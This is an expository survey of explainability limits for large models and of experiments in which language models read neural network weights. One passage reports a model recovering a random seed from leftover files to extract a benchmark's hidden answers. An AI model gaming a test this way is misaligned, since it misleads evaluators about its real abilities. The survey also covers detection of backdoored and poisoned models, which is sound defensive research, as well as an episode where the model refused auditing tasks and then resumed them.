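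The commentary gives no evidence for the limit of four reasons. The apartment experiments fit the idea that lay readers can't use a long list, but those readers were using the list to calculate a price. Someone who only wants to check their record for mistakes might easily manage ten items, and would want the list to include the incorrect one.

### A formula as an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice had to decide what this right requires. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide the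 required information, and a second court had to enforce that decision.

According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the administrative court in Vienna held that the customer should receive, among other things, the data behind the score and the formula used to calculate it. It would be hard to give a more faithful explanation.

The EU court ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Earlier EU guidelines had told companies that they didn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The court went further and held that merely supplying an algorithm is not a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*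 locates this point in paragraph 59, where the court applies it to a complex mathematical formula and also to a detailed description of every step.

The court objected only to supplying a complex formula on its own, so two sentences describing Maria's scorecard would probably be acceptable. It also suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, as the last text in Maria's table does. Stating only "savings", which Regulation B allows, would probably not satisfy the court, because it names the data without describing how the lender used them.

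Companies can't refuse just because the details are a trade secret. They must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The full formula may therefore go to an official who can have it examined, while the customer gets a shorter text.

The lender can easily describe how it used Maria's data in her scorecard and keep the description concise. A company whose model has hundreds of interacting inputs may struggle to do both.

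## Why explanations lengthen as parameters are added

Large models seem hard to explain because they are large. The usual argument for this is about counting, and it has four premises:

1. A complete explanation singles out the model's function from every other function it could have been.
2. Different functions therefore need different texts.
3. Each free parameter allows more functions, so the short texts eventually run out.
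4. Readers can cope with only a limited amount of text.

If all four are true, a model with enough parameters will usually have no complete explanation that anyone can take in.

### Counting functions and texts

Suppose a description only has to distinguish 16 values of each coefficient. Picking one of 16 values takes four bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Five coefficients then allow $16^5 = 2^{20}$ functions, or about a million, and picking one takes 20 bits. A better-designed language can give a few of these functions much shorter descriptions, but only 1,023 strings have fewer than ten bits, enough for about one function in a thousand. With 10,000 coefficients, picking one function takes 40,000 bits.

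Interactions between inputs make the description grow much faster. A regression with 20 inputs has 20 coefficients, leaving aside the constant. Including the product of every pair of inputs adds 190 more. If the model can multiply any number of different inputs, it has 1,048,575 possible terms, one for each non-empty selection of inputs. At four bits per term, the description grows from 80 bits to 840 with pairs and to about 4.2 million with all possible products.

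In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) estimate that a person reading nonstop at an average speed of 238 words per minute could read about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which they call extremely small for 2026, takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per parameter, so reading it would take seven years. They also cite the record for memorizing pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

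By this measure, 40,000 bits takes only five minutes to read, but the estimate assumes that every character carries as much information as possible. Prose carries far less per character. Reading an eight-word sentence for each of 10,000 coefficients would take over five hours. Readers become unable to use the list long before it reaches that length, as happened with eight coefficients in the apartment experiments.

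### Information and the number of parameters

The third premise is about all the functions that a kind of model can compute, but a particular function may still have a short description. If all 10,000 coefficients equal £3, the sentence "Each input adds £3 per unit" explains the function completely. The model still has 10,000 parameters, but they contain almost no information.

The standard measure of this information is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines as the length of the shortest program that generates an object. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies it to models, where $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function $f$ for every input. Switching to another programming language changes $K(f)$ by no more than a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator. No procedure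 can calculate $K(f)$ in general, but any program that computes $f$ gives an upper limit. A list of the parameters, together with instructions for using them, is one such program. The number of parameters therefore sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest complete explanation but does not determine that length.

Rao treats $K(f)$ as the least mental effort needed to understand a function. That seems doubtful, since a very short program can be very hard to follow, and in Lage and colleagues' experiments, naming recurring combinations shortened the rules but slowed readers down. Suzuki and Wang make the weaker assumption that shortness is necessary for an explanation to be understandable, but not sufficient.

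Different parameters can also give a neural network the same function. The network in Merry and colleagues' example has two hidden layers of 16 units, and reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. The network's 336 weights take 1,344 bits at four bits each, and ignoring the order of the units saves at most 88 bits.

Networks can fill most of this space with information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which can't be compressed, and measured how much they stored. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per parameter, close to the four bits assumed above. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter in its models, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as two to four. Despite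 these differences, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a network has memorized a million random digits, a complete explanation of it has to include those digits, because saying that it stores a list of digits only summarizes what it does.

Most training data aren't random, though. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that common designs and training methods strongly favour simple, compressible functions over the complicated ones that the same network could compute. A trained network may therefore need a much shorter explanation than its capacity suggests, but nobody can calculate how much shorter. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey, urges caution about such appeals to simplicity. Classical learning theorists measured the simplicity of whole classes of models and proved that it helps them generalize to new data.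 Newer accounts rely on a preference for simpler models among those that fit the data perfectly, and the survey argues that this change leaves a gap in explaining why networks generalize.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for the smallest set of weight components that matters for a given input, but calls the length of this set's description "merely a proxy" for the length of a description of the computation. A few components could still take part in a calculation that is long and hard to follow.

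### Shorter texts and what they cost

Few readers need a complete explanation, so the first premise is the easiest to give up. An explanation can be shorter if it is approximate, groups inputs together or serves a narrower purpose.

Suppose, as a best case for approximation, that a model has 10,000 inputs, each either present or absent, with whole-pound coefficients spread evenly from £0 to £15 in no particular order. If each input is present half the time, independently of the others, the average prediction is £37,500. The sentence "each input that is present adds about £7.50" replaces 40,000 bits of coefficients, and its typical error is only £230, or 0.6%.

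The sentence is less accurate than it seems, because the model's predictions typically vary by only about £440 and the sentence doesn't account for 27% of their variance. In the worst case, for someone who has exactly the 5,000 inputs worth £8 or more, the model predicts £57,500 and the sentence gives £37,500. Readers also can't use the sentence to work out which input to check.

Grouping inputs by coefficient shortens an explanation only if the reader already knows which inputs belong to each group. In the same model, 16 sentences could give every coefficient exactly, one for the inputs worth £0, another for those worth £1, and so on. But the text would also have to list the members of each group. Without a pattern, that takes four bits per input, or 40,000 bits in total, so grouping saves nothing. "Every prescription for a heart drug adds £12" works for pharmacists because they learn in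 their training which drugs those are.

An explanation can be much shorter if its purpose is narrower. If only 12 of the 10,000 inputs are present for a particular customer, their 12 coefficients explain the prediction exactly, but they may be useless for the next customer. Rao suggests that regulators could specify, for each purpose, the inputs an explanation must cover, the largest acceptable error and the permitted kind of explanation.

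Rao also claims that, for functions with limited steepness, the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the size of the region it covers. The proof works if the region is small enough for one number to describe the output well enough. For larger regions, the proof divides the region into pieces and has a program look up the right number for each piece, but doesn't count the space needed to store those numbers. The claim can't be right for large regions, because a local explanation becomes a global one when its region includes every input.

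Data with 1,000 inputs often vary in far fewer independent ways, perhaps ten. An explanation that only has to be accurate for such data can be much shorter than one that also covers combinations of inputs that never occur. However, it could have large errors on unusual inputs, which are often the ones people ask about.

### Explaining the parts and the whole

Merry and colleagues offer a different account of why large models are hard to explain, based on how the parts of an explanation fit together. They annotate each part of a model with a hypothesis, which is a readable claim about what the part does, and evidence for that claim. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and seeing what changes. Readers may understand the hypothesis without being able to follow the evidence.

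A leaf annotation explains a single part of a model, and a composition annotation explains how parts that already have explanations combine. A reader who knows what age and blood pressure each contribute to a risk score still doesn't know whether the model adds the two contributions, multiplies them or does something more complicated. Composition annotations can also be combined, until one at the top covers the whole model. Merry and colleagues call a model inherently explainable if it has such a hierarchy, covering every part and explaining every combination. They present this as a sufficient condition, so a model that doesn't meet it might be explainable in some other way.

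Merry and colleagues' regression with 10,000 inputs shows why they separate the two kinds of annotation. Annotating the leaves is trivial, since each annotation only states a coefficient. The composition can also be described in one sentence saying that all the inputs add up, so the regression formally passes the test. But their definition also requires an explanation to be understandable to its audience and serve its purpose, and that sentence doesn't show which inputs matter. They conclude that the model isn't explainable in any useful sense unless someone can organize its inputs into meaningful groups, such as medications and laboratory values. If a program generated the 10,000 inputs, there may be no such groups.

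A decision tree can be large without having this problem. Each path from the top of the tree to a prediction is a rule, and exactly one rule applies to any input. This is enough to explain how the rules combine, however many there are.

Explanation fails at much smaller sizes for dense neural networks, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The structure of Merry and colleagues' small network doesn't show where one meaningful part ends and another begins. Its 336 connections have $2^{336}$ possible subsets, or about $1.4 \times 10^{101}$, so they conclude that a search for meaningful parts is intractable. In a sparse network, the missing connections would suggest where to look.

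The lack of natural boundaries is an obstacle, but the number of subsets is weak evidence that a network's parts are hard to find. A regression with 336 inputs has just as many subsets of connections, and its parts are obvious. The difficulty depends on whether there is a good way to search, which experiments on networks can test.

### A worked account of PREDICT

To show that the method works for a real model, Merry and colleagues annotated PREDICT, which estimates the risk of heart disease or stroke within five years. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it, and its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients. It has 12 inputs and three interactions, with separate coefficients for women and men. The model adds up weighted inputs to get a number $\eta$ and then calculates

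$$\text{risk} = 1 - S_0^{\exp(\eta)}$$

where $S_0$ is the probability of going five years without such an event when $\eta$ is zero. For women, $S_0$ is 0.9832, so the starting risk is 1.7%. If the woman smokes, the exponent is 1.86 times as large, and the risk becomes 3.1%.

The account has 12 leaf annotations, one for each input. The leaf for age, for example, has the hypothesis that each extra year raises the risk by 7–8% in relative terms, with the coefficients as evidence. Four composition annotations group the inputs into demographics; biomarkers; behaviour and other illnesses; and treatment. A final one explains that the four groups add up to $\eta$ and gives the formula for the risk.

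Some of the leaves do more than translate a coefficient. Patients who take drugs for high blood pressure have a higher predicted risk, by 40% for women and 34% for men. The annotation adds a necessary warning that this doesn't mean the drugs are harmful, since doctors prescribe them to people already at risk. Elsewhere, the text claims that smoking acts "through endothelial dysfunction and thrombosis". This may be medically correct, but the evidence listed is a sum of three terms, which can't support a claim about blood vessels.

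The account also contains errors. The text gives former smokers a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, while the ratios printed below it are 1.09 and 1.08, or 8–9%. For diabetes, the account says that the condition roughly doubles the risk at age 40 and multiplies it by 1.4 to 1.5 at age 70. The printed coefficients give different figures:

| Effect of diabetes on the risk ratio | In the account | From the coefficients |
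|---|---|---|
| Women aged 40 | 2.04 | 2.47 |
| Men aged 40 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| Women aged 70 | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Men aged 70 | 1.48 | 1.21 |

The most informative mistake is in the composition. The effect of blood pressure is weaker in patients who take drugs for it, and the model has one interaction term for this. The leaves for blood pressure and for the drugs both include that term. Each leaf describes its own input correctly, but anyone who follows the final instruction and adds up all four groups will count the term twice. For a treated woman whose systolic pressure is 30 points above average, the result is then about 12% too low on the scale where the model multiplies its effects.

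A language model drafted the account in about 15 minutes, and Merry and colleagues then spent roughly two hours refining it. They also checked it against the original publications, but the paper has an unfilled placeholder for the number of hours this took. If errors remain in an account of 12 familiar inputs, checking thousands of annotations by hand looks unrealistic. However, most of these errors are easy to find automatically because the formula is available, and a program could have recalculated every ratio.

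### How wrong a short explanation must be

Rao's complexity gap theorem turns the first two premises into mathematics. Let $f$ be a model and $g$ an explanation, understood as a simpler function that stands in for the model. If

$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

for a certain fixed constant $c$, then there is at least one input for which $f$ and $g$ give different outputs.

If $f$ and $g$ agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ would be at most $K(g)$. That contradicts the assumption that $g$ is simpler, so $f$ and $g$ must differ on some input.

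The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model. A lender's model might approve every application except the one with a particular random 1,000-digit reference number. Any program for this model has to contain that number, so the model's complexity is over 3,000 bits. The explanation "It approves everyone" is very short and wrong about only one of the $10^{1000}$ possible applications. A longer reference number widens the gap in complexity without limit, but the explanation is still wrong about only one application.

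Rao also gives a lower limit for the largest error, which is the smallest difference between any of the model's outputs and another possible output. For a yes-or-no model, this again means one wrong answer. For a model that can output any price, there is always another price arbitrarily close, so the limit is zero. Rao uses this result to argue that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error at once. The argument requires the error to become substantial as models grow more complex than their explanations, which the theorem doesn't show.

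A second theorem does guarantee large errors for functions without any pattern. It concerns a model with $n$ yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, where a separate coin toss decides the output for each of the $2^n$ possible input combinations. Rao states that, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, every explanation of up to about $2^n - n$ bits is wrong for at least a quarter of these combinations.

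The proof doesn't support such a wide range. It first considers one fixed explanation and shows that the chance of it being right for three quarters of the inputs is at most

$$e^{-2^n/8} \approx 2^{-0.18 \times 2^n}$$

It then multiplies this by the number of possible explanations of up to $k$ bits, which is less than $2^{k+1}$. The result has to be no more than $2^{-n}$, which requires

$$k \le 0.18 \times 2^n - n - 1$$

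With ten inputs, the model has 1,024 outputs. The theorem as stated covers explanations of up to about 1,014 bits, but the proof covers only those of up to 173 bits.

Longer explanations can do better than the theorem allows. An explanation can list three quarters of the outputs exactly and, for the remaining quarter, give whichever answer is more common among them. That answer is right for at least half of the remaining quarter, so the explanation is wrong for at most an eighth of all inputs. It takes about $0.75 \times 2^n$ bits plus a short instruction, which is well within the stated range once $n$ is large enough. The corrected theorem still shows that random functions are hard to explain, since even an explanation with one bit for every six outputs will be badly wrong. How far this applies to a trained network depends on how much of what it computes is as patternless as coin tosses.

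For smoother functions, Rao starts from a limit on steepness. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between those inputs. One can describe such a function approximately by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and listing one output for each. If every input lies between 0 and 1 and the error must be at most a tenth of $L$, 64 squares are enough for two inputs, but the same method needs about 1.1 trillion cubes for ten. This growth comes from the number of inputs, but it describes only one way of writing the explanation, and many functions have much shorter ones.

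Rao then argues that the growth is unavoidable, stating that any explanation of $k$ bits has a largest error of at least about $L \times 2^{-k/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. As stated, this is false, because it applies to every Lipschitz function. A function that always outputs 5 is Lipschitz for any $L$, and "it always outputs 5" explains it with no error. A linear regression with ten inputs is also Lipschitz, and explaining it doesn't require a trillion cubes. The proof mistakenly treats $L$ as the amount the output changes, when it is only the most the output may change. A bound of this kind can hold only for the worst function in the class.

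### Performance and the length of an explanation

Suzuki and Wang ask when a good model can have a short and complete explanation. Their answer is an inequality. For an input $x$ and the correct output $y$, with logarithms to base 2,

$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L\,|e_x| + 2\log\left(L\,|e_x| + 1\right) \ge C(y \mid x) + c$$

Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct output, so the first term is small when the model performs well. The explanation $e_x$ has $|e_x|$ characters of up to $L$ bits each. (This $L$ is unrelated to steepness.) On the right, $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct output, and $c$ is a constant independent of the model. The same inequality holds for averages over all the cases given to the model.

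The reason is that a complete explanation helps to compress the output. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, a fixed program must be able to recover the model's probabilities from the explanation to any precision. Given those probabilities, a standard code can specify the correct output in about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation and the code together are therefore enough to reconstruct the output, and their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. (The remaining logarithm pays for marking where one part ends and the next begins.)

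Suppose a model has memorized 3,000 random digits and recites them perfectly. No short program produces these digits, which contain about 10,000 bits. Since the model is always right, the first term is zero, and the explanation must contain nearly all of those bits. At seven bits per character, the explanation needs at least 1,400 characters, apart from the constant.

If the correct output is instead a new series of 10,000 coin tosses each time, it is just as hard to compress, but even the best model can only give every series the same tiny probability. The first term is then 10,000 bits, and the inequality can hold with a very short explanation, such as "heads and tails are equally likely". Under the inequality, the explanation must be long only when the correct outputs are complicated and the model still gets them right.

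Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an understandable explanation and complete faithfulness. People usually want good performance and an understandable explanation, and they can't change the environment, so Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts that matter for the application. They can't calculate whether a real environment is complex enough for this conflict to arise. For language, they point out that programs wrote poorly until large models arrived, which suggests that no short program writes well. This is reasonable evidence, though it could also mean that nobody has found the short program yet.

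For regressions, the inequality gives only a very weak lower bound, because its right-hand side can't be much larger than the length of one output. If a model outputs a price stored in 32 bits, the inequality requires at most about five characters of explanation, and the unknown constant could easily cancel even that. Yet a complete explanation of the same model may need 40,000 bits if the model has 10,000 unrelated coefficients. The simple count of functions is the stronger argument here. But both the count and the theorem concern complete explanations, so neither shows how long a text must be if it may be wrong by 1%.

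### Reading from end to end

Suzuki and Wang assume that a text that is too long cannot be understood, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long text may be easy to follow if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that such a text always has a short equivalent, in this case the instruction to repeat "01" a million times.

A harder objection to answer is that the fourth premise sets the wrong limit, because readers only have to cope with the part they look up. People use dictionaries and tax codes without reading them from beginning to end. Similarly, someone who wants to know what one input does can find its line in a list of 10,000 coefficients in seconds.

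Reading a long explanation one entry at a time works well when a simple rule connects the entries. In a regression with 10,000 coefficients, each coefficient means the same thing whatever the others are, as long as the reader remembers that their contributions are added together. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 predictions has 1,024 rules, but each decision uses only one, which has ten conditions. A refused applicant could read that rule and ignore the others.

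Questions about the whole model, such as which inputs matter most or whether any applicant could lose points for paying a debt early, require going through every entry, not just looking up individual ones. A program can do this for a regression by sorting the coefficients, so a complete text may be useful even if it is too long for anyone to read. An official who examines a lender's formula on a customer's behalf needs the complete text, even if the customer receives only two sentences from it.

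The objection is weakest for dense neural networks, whose individual weights mean little. The 336 weights in Merry and colleagues' example would fit on a page or two, but readers could not use the list as a reference work until someone rewrote it so that each entry made sense on its own.

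## Language models that read a network's weights

In late 2026, researchers began testing whether language models could read a list of a neural network's weights and describe what the network computes. They print the weights as rows of numbers, describe the inputs and outputs, and ask the model what the network does. The prompts are long. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) found that 13,586 weights, printed to three decimal places, took up about 63,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

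### Naming a game from 17,253 weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple video game. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the network, but it correctly identified the game as Breakout, with 99% confidence. It also named the games that three similar networks play. They use "weight-space programming" for all such work, including writing the weights of new networks and editing existing ones, and consider these abilities "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms".

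Within a day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the original post combined two different techniques. Astra read raw weights without tools in only three of the eight experiments, on networks with at most 172,000 weights. Whenever it analysed a real language model, it did so by writing Python programs, as a human engineer would.

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the games were easy to recognize. The board has 10 × 10 squares, and five labelled channels show what is on each square, such as the player or a moving object. So 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect a square to one of the 32 units in the first layer. Goedecke used three lines of code to draw the size of these weights as a heatmap. In the heatmap for the Breakout network, the player appears as a horizontal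 line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. Maier (2026) makes the same point about the labels in *Weight-Space Programming* and adds that four correct answers are weak evidence.

Other researchers have replicated this result. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed the four networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, three times each, and both models named the right game every time. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which destroys the function, both models' accuracy fell to chance. Willison (2026) reports success with a much smaller model in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. Goworek and colleagues found that model less reliable. It answered correctly in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled.

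They also trained networks on three new games they had designed. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did, and it often named a familiar game whose rules didn't fit. Astra was therefore getting real information from the weights, but mainly from the layout of the input layer.

### Reading and remembering

A model can also name a network's task by recognizing familiar details and recalling where they usually occur. Kundu trained networks to play four Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the bytes with the largest weights in the network, then often identified them by recalling published maps of what each byte stores. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no matching map, and it got the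 game wrong all five times.

Kundu also gave Claude networks for four standard control tasks, all padded to eight inputs and four outputs. This happens to be the usual shape of a network for a task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. But it correctly identified all ten untrained networks in the study, so it made some use of the weights.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated the two abilities more directly, using an image classifier with about 125,000 parameters. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of pictures in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. After Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude Opus 5.5 still found the two groups from the signs of the weights. But it named the classes as if they were in the usual order, and all its interpretations of pairs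 of classes were wrong. Most of these tests were run only once.

The weights don't contain the names of the classes, so even a reader who fully understands the arithmetic needs outside knowledge or test pictures to name an output.

### A planted relationship

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, set a harder task, in which the language model had to explain a network and write a formula that imitates it. They simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. The main experiments used 20 inputs. Ten were clinical facts such as age, and ten were invented laboratory values, $l_1$ to $l_{10}$, so that medical knowledge wouldn't help.

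The simulated deaths followed a logistic regression on the clinical facts, plus at most one planted relationship with the laboratory values. In some groups this was a threshold, which added

$$0.9 \times \max(l_3 - 6,\ 0)$$

to the log odds of death. In words, each unit of $l_3$ above 6 multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and changes below 6 make no difference. Other groups had an interaction, which multiplies the odds by about five when $l_5$ and $l_8$ are both high. There were also half-strength versions and groups with no planted relationship.

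The language model's formula could contain linear terms, thresholds and products of inputs. A script compared this formula with the network on 5,000 test inputs. To check the threshold, it measured how much the output changed when $l_3$ rose from 5 to 9, and subtracted the change when $l_3$ rose from 1 to 5. The planted formula gives 2.7 − 0 = 2.7, while a straight line gives zero because both rises cover four units.

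The relationship counted as recovered if the surrogate's figure had the same sign as the network's and was at least half as large. If no relationship was planted, a figure of 0.5 or more counted as a false alarm. Liu and Yang also calculated the surrogate's R² against the network's outputs, since a formula could meet this rule and still fit badly elsewhere.

### With and without a calculator

In one condition, GPT-6 Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools. In others, it had a calculator, a tool that ran numerical code. The table shows in how many runs it recovered the planted relationship. A dash means Liu and Yang didn't run that combination.

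| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with the weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

When the network had 3,457 weights, Astra without tools still found the threshold in all three runs but found the interaction in only one. The surrogates also became erratic, with R² ranging from 0.88 to −0.54 for networks of this size with no planted relationship. A negative R² means the surrogate did worse than giving every patient the same prediction.

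Astra's replies explain the failures. It had planned to calculate the network's output for many inputs but couldn't do that much arithmetic unaided, so it worked out how the output changed around one typical patient and extended that as a straight line. The slopes were correct, but a straight-line formula can't represent an interaction between inputs.

With the calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. Its surrogates had an R² of 0.88 to 0.98. The runs took a median of 13 minutes, compared with 23 to 62 minutes for runs without tools. Three other GPT-6 models read the networks about as accurately with the calculator, although Liu and Yang tested each only once per network.

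Astra's success without tools on small networks didn't depend on recognizing a familiar pattern of numbers. Liu and Yang took two networks with 105 weights, reordered the hidden units, and reversed the signs of all incoming and outgoing weights for half of the units. The units use the function tanh, and since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the two reversals cancel out. The lists of weights looked completely different, but the functions were the same. Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths, which went from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other.

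Astra succeeded on a network five times as large as this one in the Breakout experiment, but there it only had to name the game, which takes a rough idea of which inputs matter. Writing a formula requires following the calculation from the inputs to the output.

### Access to the weights or only to predictions

An auditor has white-box access if they can inspect a model's weights, and black-box access if they can only submit inputs and see the predictions. Astra had black-box access in 18 of the calculator runs and did just as well. This makes sense for these networks, because an auditor can find the threshold without seeing the weights, by raising $l_3$ step by step with the other inputs fixed until the bend appears at 6.

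Liu and Yang also tested an audit in which nobody told Astra what to look for. They trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. As a result, the network estimated these women's odds of death at about a fifth of what a network trained on correct records estimated. With the calculator, Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six runs, three of them with black-box access. On the network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm in six runs. Without tools, and with clearer instructions, it found the group in two of three runs, but set the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

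At first, with only the instruction "Answer the user's request", Astra refused 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network. The audit required finding groups whose predicted risk was lower or higher than their other characteristics implied, and Astra objected that this had no definite answer without a reference. That is correct. How much a garden adds to the price of a house, for example, depends on which home it is compared with. With a longer instruction to choose a reference, name it and carry on, Astra declined none of 24 tasks.

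Ordinary programs did nearly as well. A script with only black-box access searched every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions, with an optional age limit. It found the group in under a second, including when the age limit was 70. A more general script, based on a decision tree, missed the group. Liu and Yang point out that they designed the first script's search knowing what kind of group they had planted, whereas Astra had to design its own.

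Repairing the network was the only task that required the weights, and Astra was weakest at it. Even when it had the calculator and the group's name, its best repairs changed other patients' predictions more than a scripted repair did.

Astra described the networks accurately, including their noise. On networks with no planted relationship, it listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These were small but real irregularities in what the networks computed, and Astra gave their sizes correctly. Some also appeared in three networks trained on different samples of the same patients, although they weren't in the formula that produced the data. It would be a mistake to read these relationships as medical findings, because they only describe what the networks compute.

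### When predictions are not enough

Black-box access works only if a reasonable number of predictions reveals the behaviour. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) includes a task where such access does not work. Its benchmark has 210 tasks on small networks. Language models may write programs to analyse the weights, but they may not train anything or run a network more than 50 times.

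In this task, a network of about 20 units contains six counters, each returning to its starting value after a fixed number of steps. Astra had to work out how many steps each of the network's four outputs takes to repeat. The answer can exceed ten trillion, but one permitted run shows only 1,024 steps.

Astra read the counters' periods from the weights and used the Chinese remainder theorem to combine them. Suppose an output switches on whenever a 7-step counter is at 3 and an 11-step counter is at 5. The step number must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 5 when divided by 11. Because 7 and 11 have no common factor, the theorem guarantees exactly one such number from 0 to 76, which is 38, so the output switches on at step 38 and every 77 steps after that. Together, six counters with periods of around 150 and no common factors would take over 11 trillion steps to repeat. Astra solved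 all 20 versions of this task without running the network.

It also passed all 448 attempts at problems whose answer follows from the weights alone. Across the benchmark, it passed 1,218 attempts, and in 570 of them it never ran the network. A program can calculate with weights in many ways without feeding inputs through the network, and some of these calculations give proofs that no number of test runs could provide.

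Astra did much worse when the answer depended on how a network treats photographs that Astra couldn't see. On reading tasks, it passed all 60 attempts where the answer didn't depend on such photographs and 65 of 126 where it did. One task was to name the shuffled outputs of a network that classifies 12 pet breeds. Astra matched outputs to breeds by how similar their weights were, so confusing two similar-looking breeds was enough to fail. On the versions that gave few or no names, it passed two of 12 attempts.

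Astra had some early successes without understanding the network. The files for several tasks contained random numbers left over from before training, and Astra used them to recover the random number generator's seed and then the hidden answers. After Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani rebuilt the affected tasks, Astra's passes at naming shuffled outputs fell from four of five to none.

Newer models are better. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani picked some of the problems on which GPT-6 Astra had done worst, including 15 that depended on unseen photographs. GPT-6 Astra had passed one of the 15, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed eight and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14. Choosing problems that one model had failed exaggerates the gap, but the newer models' results show that most of these problems were solvable.

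### A model trained to read weights

As far as is publicly known, the language models in these experiments had no special training for reading weights. In October 2026, a few weeks before the Breakout result, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (*Weight Oracles*, 2026) had trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to read transformers with only about 2,000 weights.

Kabra and colleagues first tested whether Qwen could work out a transformer's output from its weights. When Qwen had to calculate a whole block's output in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. The block adds its result to its own input, and the input alone is enough to get 45% of the answers right, so Qwen had learned to ignore the block's weights. Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into five passes in which Qwen only multiplied numbers by weights, while ordinary code did the other steps. Accuracy rose to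 99%. As in Liu and Yang's experiments, the difficulty was in doing the calculation rather than seeing the weights.

Next they trained Qwen to answer 17 fixed questions about a transformer, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" (units that never respond). They wanted to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Black-box testing is poor at finding them because the tester would have to guess the trigger. Training included only harmless defects and no backdoors.

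Kabra and colleagues used the answers to give each transformer a suspicion score. A randomly chosen transformer with a backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time for the most easily detected type of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four types, including some designed to avoid detection. The latter figure fell to 73% when they started from the version of Qwen that had learned to calculate outputs, so learning to calculate outputs helped little with describing weights and sometimes hindered it.

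These answers describe abnormalities in the weights, such as an unusually strong pathway, but not what the backdoor does. The method also flagged 20% of clean transformers at the setting that caught 94% of the easiest type. Goworek and colleagues found a similar limit with GPT-6 Astra. In all ten attempts, it picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never identified the trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

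### Finding an explanation and stating it

A large network may be hard to explain because the explanation is hard to find or because it is long. The experiments mainly concern the first difficulty. The statement "Each unit of $l_3$ above 6 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.5" is just as short for a network with 38,401 weights as for one with 353. Without tools, Astra found such relationships less reliably as the networks grew, but with a calculator it found them at every size.

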